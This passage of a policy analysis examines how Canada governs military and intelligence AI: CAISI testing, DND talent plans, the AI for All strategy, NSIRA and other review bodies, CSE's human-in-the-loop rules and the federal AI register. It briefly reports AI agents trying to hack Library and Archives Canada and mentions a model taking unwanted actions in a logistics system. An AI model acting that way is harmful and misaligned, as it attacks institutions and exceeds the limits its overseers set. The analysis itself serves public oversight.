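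The larger change is that models can now act as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, using other software as they go, with much less supervision than a chatbot. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) warns that such systems "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors". The Cyber Centre is part of CSE, which answers to the Minister of National Defence, yet it describes a defence environment quite unlike the one in the minister's own AI strategy. Agents are also a threat from outside. Cole (2026) reported in *An AI tried to hack Canada. Is that a warning?* that the research firm Transluce had told Ottawa about unidentified AI agents that tried to hack Library and Archives Canada over the summer. The government said it had no indication that the agents had compromised any data.

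The strategy's definition of general AI is demanding, and people still argue about whether any system meets it. One could therefore defend the strategy on the technicality that today's models are very capable but not general, so it still covers them. This is probably the sensible reading.

But the reading doesn't settle how to test general-purpose models. The navy's engine-failure predictor did one task, and its developers could check its warnings against repair logs. A general-purpose model does many tasks, so no single error rate describes it. It may summarise reports well but invent a detail in a casualty estimate, or take an unwanted action when connected to a logistics system. Testers therefore have to look for failures that nobody specified in advance. CAISI and its partners are trying to develop this kind of evaluation, which is what a defence plan written around narrow tools is most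 likely to lack.

CAISI could not help defence with everything. A lot of military AI is narrow, such as software that classifies sonar returns or spots vehicles in drone video, and defence scientists probably know more about testing it than CAISI does. Although CAISI is the civilian institute for advanced AI, its CIFAR stream was, in Lowey's account, to begin with known and emerging harms such as deepfakes, privacy and bias, and leave aside the longer-term danger from AI much more intelligent than people.

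### The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy as a source of talent

Most of the people who could do this testing work in or around institutions that the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy built. The 2017 federal budget gave the strategy $125 million, and the 2021 budget added up to $443.8 million over ten years. The strategy's three national institutes are Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme has funded more than 150 leading researchers to work in Canada, according to ISED.

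DND wants to draw on this. In its strategy the Department of National Defence proposed a defence innovation "ecosystem" that would build on the civilian one, and cited CIFAR's experience as proof that it could be done. The department's ideas include:

- exchanges of staff with universities and companies, and assignments that let specialists move between sectors
- new training paths that lead from universities into defence work
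- grand challenges, hackathons and design sessions with start-ups
- more use of DND's existing research centres and its grant programmes for outside experts and innovators
- new funding for priority military capabilities.

The list is reasonable, but the department set no target for exchanges, gave no budget and named no agreement with CIFAR or an institute. The department also wanted a say in how the civilian programmes develop, so that their design would include defence and security interests. That would partly answer the complaint by Simpson and colleagues that defence is an afterthought in the national effort.

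CIFAR's example is weaker evidence than the department suggested. CIFAR succeeded by giving strong researchers money and freedom in an open academic culture, where people publish and work with colleagues anywhere. Defence research often requires security clearances and limits on publication. The department recognized part of this problem. It noted that academics work in global networks that are hard to secure, and promised guidelines for trusted partnerships. Some researchers will also have moral objections to defence work. In 2017, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of Canada's most prominent AI researchers, were among those who asked Prime Minister Justin Trudeau to support a ban on autonomous weapons.

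Under AI for All, the government plans to expand the pool of talent by increasing the number of AI Chairs from 130 to nearly 200 and speeding up the entry of skilled AI workers from abroad. It also promised $130 million to help the institutes turn research into companies. Defence will benefit only if it can recruit some of these people. Private firms pay more, and newly arrived researchers may struggle to get a clearance. Civilian programmes also cannot fix a problem within DND, whose own specialists have said that working on AI hurt their careers.

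### What AI for All offers defence

ISED's AI for All mentions defence in several places, though usually in a sentence or less. The Network for Strategic Analysis therefore slightly overstated the omission when it called the document "silent" on security and military matters.

The strategy has five priority sectors: health, energy and natural resources, transportation, agriculture, and manufacturing and robotics. Investments in these sectors must also "prioritize dual-use applications" and align with the country's protection, sovereignty and security objectives, because of Canada's security commitments and the Defence Industrial Strategy, the government's separate plan for the defence industry. In manufacturing, ISED said that AI and robotics would make defence production, among other things, more competitive.

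A company that makes vision software for mining trucks could therefore improve its chances of federal funding by showing that the software would also guide a military vehicle. This could help DND, which often needs technology that civilian firms have already developed. Civilian programmes may also end up paying for the early stages of military systems, long before DND takes charge of a project and begins its own ethics process. ISED did not explain how officials would weigh military value against civilian value, or what applicants would have to do to align with the Defence Industrial Strategy. It also attached no conditions on military use to the funding.

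The government also promised to work with police, security and intelligence agencies to speed up the research, testing and deployment of Canadian AI for fraud prevention, cyber defence, threat detection and data protection. Another commitment was to work with frontier AI companies and foreign partners to protect critical systems from national security threats that advanced AI creates. CSE is the obvious partner for the cyber work, but ISED did not name an agency or say whether CAISI would take part in the testing.

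ISED warned that dependence on foreign foundation models could give others leverage, "especially in sensitive government or defence applications", and the government plans to support Canadian models such as Cohere's. It will also invest in secure digital systems for its own operations, including cloud computing that Canada controls. This investment may be the most useful promise for DND, whose digital group reported that it lacked the money for secure cloud foundations. But the strategy gives no amount for the investment and does not mention DND as a recipient.

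ISED listed defence AI alongside safety and standards as subjects of joint work with the United Kingdom. The partnership the two governments renewed in October 2026 covers safety evaluation, standards and information sharing, and the Cabinet Office did not mention defence AI when announcing it. Any military cooperation is presumably arranged separately between the defence ministries.

None of the key actions in the AI for All strategy sets a rule for military AI. The government committed to a "human-in-the-loop" approach for meaningful decisions, but in a passage about public services. It also plans a Trusted AI Certification programme to help Canadians identify trustworthy products. DND could require that certificate from its suppliers, which would be an easy way to bring a civilian standard into defence procurement, but the government does not ask it to do so in the strategy.

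### The complaint about thin safety detail

Critics said much the same about the civilian side. On the day of the launch, *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (Ha, 2026) reported that the plan had specific targets for jobs and business adoption but lacked details on how it would protect Canadians from harm. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* reported that Conservatives and independent experts called the plan "very short on details".

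In the strategy, the government answers that safety and adoption go together, because people will not use technology they do not trust, and that it will keep updating the plan as AI changes. It can also point to the new money for CAISI and to the privacy and online safety bills it tabled within days. In September 2026 Solomon convened ministers from like-minded countries to discuss AI safety, and three days later Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations. In November Canada joined other governments and developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere in another declaration (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

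Cole criticised the moves Ottawa had made by early October as "diffuse allusions to cooperation and dialogue". Solomon had floated a "technology stability board", modelled on the international body that monitors the financial system, but it would need American and Chinese support to matter. The government's guidelines for responsible data centres were voluntary. Cole's criticism seems a little harsh on the bills and CAISI's budget, which are real commitments, but fair about the declarations. Cole also asked what would happen if the next attack by AI agents succeeded against a target such as the Department of National Defence. CAISI has published advice on containing agents and CSE's Cyber Centre has published advice on adopting them, but Ottawa has not said publicly whether the two bodies would work together to respond to such an attack.

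## Who reviews military and intelligence uses of AI

No civilian regulator supervises military AI, so outside checks come from bodies that Parliament set up for other purposes. The main one is the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an independent body that examines federal security and intelligence work after the fact. The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP), a group of MPs and senators with security clearances, reviews some of the same work. The Privacy Commissioner, the Auditor General and the House of Commons defence committee can each examine some aspects of military and intelligence AI.

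| Body | What it may examine | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSIRA | Everything CSE and CSIS do; national security or intelligence activities elsewhere, including DND and the CAF | Everything except Cabinet confidences | Recommend |
| NSICOP | Security and intelligence policy and activities, though a minister can block review of an ongoing operation | Classified material, with more exceptions | Recommend |
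| Privacy Commissioner | How federal institutions handle personal information | Relevant records except Cabinet confidences | Recommend |
| Auditor General | Spending and management | Information the audit needs | Recommend |
| House defence committee | Defence policy and spending | Mostly unclassified material | Summon witnesses and recommend |

None of the five review bodies can order the CAF to switch off an AI system. In their 2024 AI strategy, DND and the CAF promised to respond to review bodies, but that promise does not commit them to following the bodies' recommendations.

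### Does NSIRA's mandate cover combat?

Unlike the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, NSIRA's mandate clearly covers the CAF. The *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Act* (2019) includes the Canadian Forces in its definition of "department". Section 8 lets NSIRA review "any activity" of CSE or CSIS, but only those activities of other departments that relate to "national security or intelligence". The Act's definitions section does not define "national security" or "intelligence".

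Combat probably does not "relate to" national security merely because the military carries it out. A war that Canada fights surely relates to its national security in the ordinary sense, but on that reading nearly everything the CAF does would qualify, and the limit on NSIRA's review would have no purpose. The preceding paragraph of the statute lets NSIRA review all of CSE's and CSIS's work, so Parliament presumably meant to give it less of the military's. Other federal laws also treat national defence and national security as separate ideas. The Canada Evidence Act, for example, lists both as interests that disclosure could injure.

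The word "intelligence" gives NSIRA a better basis for reviewing military AI. The hypothetical program that suggests targets from drone video does an imagery analyst's work when it picks out vehicles, so NSIRA could reasonably ask where the training data came from, how often the program was wrong and what analysts did with its suggestions. The commander's decision to strike and the guidance software in a missile are much harder to classify as intelligence. The Act doesn't specify where analysis ends and fighting begins, and the two may be seconds apart in a fast targeting system.

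NSIRA's practice supports this split. It opened its review of *Department of National Defence/Canadian Armed Forces's Open source intelligence Activities* under the "national security or intelligence" paragraph, and the review examined collection for approved military operations. Intelligence work evidently stays within NSIRA's mandate even when it serves an operation.

What NSIRA can review also depends on who runs the software. CSE may give the CAF technical and operational help, working under the CAF's legal authority. That help is still a CSE activity, so NSIRA could review all of CSE's part in it. If the CAF ran the same program itself, NSIRA would first have to show that the program was linked to security or intelligence.

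Within its mandate, NSIRA can see legally privileged material and decides for itself whether information is relevant to a review. It could therefore ask for the parts of DND's AI Project Inventory that bear on intelligence. It must also review how the military implements any new ministerial direction on national security or intelligence, so a direction from the defence minister on AI in intelligence work would require a review.

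### What NSIRA has found at defence

NSIRA has not published a review specifically of the military's use of AI, but its most recent published work on the military comes close. The Canadian Press' *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities* (2026) reports that DND and the CAF have the legal authority to collect public information online for intelligence, but that NSIRA found weak privacy protection and oversight. The military did not systematically record which approved operation each search served. It also buys data from companies and had not evaluated 15 suppliers that specialise in information about individuals.

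These record-keeping failures matter more when software does the analysis. If nobody writes down the lawful purpose, an analyst who read a few hundred posts may still remember it, but nobody can recover it from a model that sorted millions of purchased records. DND and the CAF have committed to very little. DND said that they were reviewing the findings and assessing options to strengthen governance "where appropriate".

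NSIRA also has less access in practice than it has on paper. *6 years on, Canada's intelligence watchdog says it still struggles to access government documents* (Malone, 2025) reports that NSIRA complained of "institutional resistance" across the security agencies. NSIRA can also face resistance when it tries to publish. *Armed Forces, DND suing watchdog to block publication of critical report* (Unpublished, 2025) reports that DND and the CAF went to the Federal Court in August 2025 to quash NSIRA's decision to release a redacted review from 2023. The review had found that some of the military's handling of human sources might break the law. DND and the CAF argued that NSIRA had unreasonably refused some redactions needed to protect national defence and legal advice. They may be right about particular passages, but such disputes mean that a reviewer with full access could still spend years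 making its findings public.

### The AI review of October 2025

On 27 October 2025 NSIRA told ministers, in *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), that it had begun to examine how departments define, use and govern AI in security and intelligence work. Definitions matter because a department could leave software out of its AI policies by calling it "analytics". NSIRA wants the review to provide a baseline for later reviews and identify gaps and risks that need attention.

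Marie Deschamps, NSIRA's chair, addressed the letter about the review to thirteen ministers, including Prime Minister Mark Carney, defence minister David McGuinty and AI minister Evan Solomon. Copies went to the Chief of the Defence Staff, DND's deputy minister, the head of CSE and the deputy minister of ISED, so the letter reached both the military and civilian sides of federal AI policy. Less expected recipients included the Canadian Food Inspection Agency.

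NSIRA reminded them that it is entitled to see classified and privileged information, and said it might ask for interviews, surveys and access to systems. The review "may also include independent inspections of some technical systems". Inspections would be valuable because a policy document cannot show how often a model is wrong. But the letter that opened the open-source review contains the same sentence, so it looks like standard wording rather than a plan specific to AI.

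NSIRA's status page, last updated in December 2025, lists the AI review as in progress, and no public report appears to have been released by December 2026. That is not unusually slow. NSIRA announced the open-source review in a letter to Bill Blair no later than May 2025, when he left the defence portfolio, and the findings became public at least seventeen months later, in November 2026. At that pace, the AI report would become public in spring 2027 at the earliest. Ministers will see it sooner, because NSIRA sends them the classified version first.

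The review is limited to "national security and intelligence activities", as is the mandate, so it could examine AI in defence intelligence thoroughly and still omit weapons.

### The other four reviewers

NSICOP's mandate uses the same words, "national security or intelligence". However, under the *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (Justice Canada, 2017), the responsible minister can stop a review of an ongoing operation by determining that the review would injure national security. The minister must give the committee reasons and tell it when this is no longer the case. This power could delay a review of AI used in a current military deployment until the software is out of date. Ministers can also withhold some operational secrets, and the prime minister can have sensitive passages removed from a report before Parliament sees it.

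In its first annual report, the committee recommended that the government consider giving defence intelligence an explicit basis in statute, which CSE and CSIS already had. Its 2020 *Special Report on the Collection, Use, Retention and Dissemination of Information* examined how defence intelligence handles Canadians' data. The committee is now reviewing how effective Canada's foreign intelligence collection is. This work could well touch on AI, since CSE and the military both collect such intelligence, but the secretariat refused to discuss the review's scope, according to The Canadian Press' *MPs, senators on intelligence committee scrutinize Canada's ability to spy overseas* (2026).

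The Privacy Act covers both DND and the CAF, so the Privacy Commissioner can investigate a military system that uses information about identifiable people, whether or not the system is used for intelligence. This would include the CAF promotion tool that the Directive does not cover. In the commissioner's best-known AI case, the office found in 2021 that the RCMP, the federal police, had broken the Act by using Clearview AI's database of faces scraped from the internet. The RCMP disagreed with the finding but agreed to follow the recommendations, though the commissioner could not have ordered it to. A sonar classifier would be outside the office's remit because it handles no personal information.

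The Auditor General is perhaps the most underrated of these reviewers. The office can audit the spending and management of any defence program, including weapons, whether or not it counts as intelligence. Its June 2025 audit of the F-35 fighter purchase, for example, found that the estimated cost had risen from $19 billion to $27.7 billion in about two years. The office could similarly check whether DND has the milestones and indicators it promised in its AI strategy. It would be less suited to deciding whether a targeting program is accurate enough, and auditors do not judge the merits of government policy.

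The House defence committee can study military AI, call the minister and ask the government for a formal response to its report. Its members usually work without classified material and have little time. The Department of National Defence's *Standing Committee on National Defence (NDDN)* (2025), a set of briefing notes for McGuinty's appearance that December, shows a two-hour meeting on the extra spending requested for DND and CSE. The notes cover topics including personnel, procurement and infrastructure. An MP with only a few minutes for questions would need to consider AI a high priority to ask about it.

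### CSE has an approver, the CAF does not

CSE is under closer supervision than the CAF and is more open about what it does with AI. Its *Communications Security Establishment Canada Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes software that translates intercepted material and a classifier that quarantines previously unseen malware. CSE linguists check machine translations before anyone uses them in reporting or decisions. CSE is also building a risk process for new uses of AI. It names CAISI among the bodies it wants to engage on testing models, though this is only a stated intention.

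Unlike DND, CSE defines "human-in-the-loop". A system qualifies if it requires human interaction before it has an effect, and a subject expert must validate any output that supports a decision. The definition is somewhat loose, because "interaction" could be a single click and one passage of the strategy applies the rule only "wherever appropriate". It is still more detailed than anything the CAF has published on human control of lethal force.

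The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge who works part-time and is independent of CSE, must approve some of its work in advance. The commissioner reviews the minister's reasons for authorising activities that might break Canadian law or intrude on Canadians' privacy, and the activities can't go ahead unless the commissioner finds them reasonable. The *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026) records 14 decisions in 2025. The commissioner, Simon Noël, approved 13 in full and rejected part of one from CSIS.

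These approvals cover activities, not particular software, so Noël does not certify models, but he can ask about them indirectly. CSE may not target Canadians, and in one 2025 decision he wrote that the steps CSE takes to respect that rule matter more than how it words its internal threshold. If a model helped decide who was foreign, he would have an obvious reason to ask about its error rate. The Canadian Press (2026) reported in January that NSIRA had found CSE in breach of the rule against targeting Canadians over the analysis of an electronic device.

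Even at CSE, no independent official has to approve foreign cyber operations, the area where AI comes closest to being a weapon. CSE's *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) lists 13 ministerial authorisations, nine of which went through the commissioner. The other four were for foreign cyber operations, such as wrecking a ransomware group's servers. Those need the defence minister's approval and, for active operations, the foreign minister's consent. CSE said in its AI strategy that it was exploring AI for these operations with DND.

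The Canadian Armed Forces (CAF) has no counterpart to the Intelligence Commissioner for any of its work. Its lawyers and commanders approve operations inside the chain of command, since it would be impractical for a part-time judge to rule on each strike. At the Communications Security Establishment, however, the commissioner reviews categories of activity in advance rather than individual cases. If Parliament created the power, a similar official could in principle review the CAF's bulk collection of personal data, or the conditions under which it may use a type of targeting software.

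### What the federal AI register leaves out

The nearest thing the public has to an inventory is the register of federal AI uses that the Treasury Board published on 28 November 2025. It covers over 400 systems from 42 institutions, from early research to tools in daily use (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). An entry can show what a system is for, who uses it, who built it, what data it draws on and whether it uses personal information. That would be a decent start for an ordinary DND office tool.

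The number of DND entries in the *Government Of Canada AI Register (Minimum Viable Product)* is no guide to how many AI systems DND and the CAF have. According to the Secretariat's description, officials compiled the register from existing material, including algorithmic impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. The CAF does not have to complete those assessments, and DND is slow to answer information requests. The Maple's *As military spending soars defence department fails on transparency* reports that DND answered 43 percent on time in 2024–25, and that 537 of the late ones were more than a year late. The Secretariat also warns that some register entries are incomplete. A system may be missing from the register because it is secret, because officials overlooked it or because it does not exist.

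The entries also omit information a reviewer would want. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa, a law professor, suggested that the government add links to impact assessments and say whether and at what point a person oversees the system. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86 percent of the systems were for internal use. They argue that the register presents AI as reliable equipment and hides the judgement, training and uncertainty involved in using it, so people can see a system without being able to challenge it. This is a fair criticism of the civilian entries, but the public may not be able to see combat software at all.

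The current version of the register is a draft for consultation. The government has promised a second version by the end of 2026, and its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* says the register should cover how models were trained, how officials check quality and bias, and what security measures are in place. In June 2026, the government reported "substantial progress".

### How much could the agencies disclose?

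In 2024 the National Security Transparency Advisory Group, a federal advisory body, called on the security agencies to publish detailed descriptions of the AI they use and intend to use, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Spy watchdog reviewing Canadian security agencies' use of artificial intelligence* (2026). The group's report, Public Safety Canada's *The Digitization of National Security* (2024), also encouraged the government to consider amending laws such as AIDA to improve oversight of federal AI. CSIS and CSE agreed that transparency was important but said their mandates limited what they could reveal.

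There are good reasons for some secrecy. An attacker who knew which features CSE's malware classifier looks for could write malware without them, and an army that knew what a targeting program misses could camouflage its trucks to avoid detection. Even a plain list of systems might reveal to an adversary where Canada has and hasn't invested. Scassa accepts that disclosing some national security and cyber defence systems may be against the public interest.

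But this argument concerns details, and the agencies' own conduct suggests that the existence and purpose of many systems can be public. CSE has disclosed that it uses AI for translation and against malware. CSIS said in CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026) that it puts AI tools through algorithmic impact assessments and was about to test them for transcription. The federal register already includes a Transport Canada tool that monitors conflict zones for threats to passenger aircraft. The CAF could probably disclose that it uses software to analyse drone video, that a person must check each result, and which office tested the software, while keeping the error rates and sensor data secret.

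The classified part of the list could go to a reviewer with security clearance. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) could already receive a full classified list of intelligence systems, because it has the right to request one. For AI used only in combat, no standing body outside the military has both a clear mandate to judge how the software performs and the technical staff to do it. A classified list of those systems would therefore also need a new reviewer.
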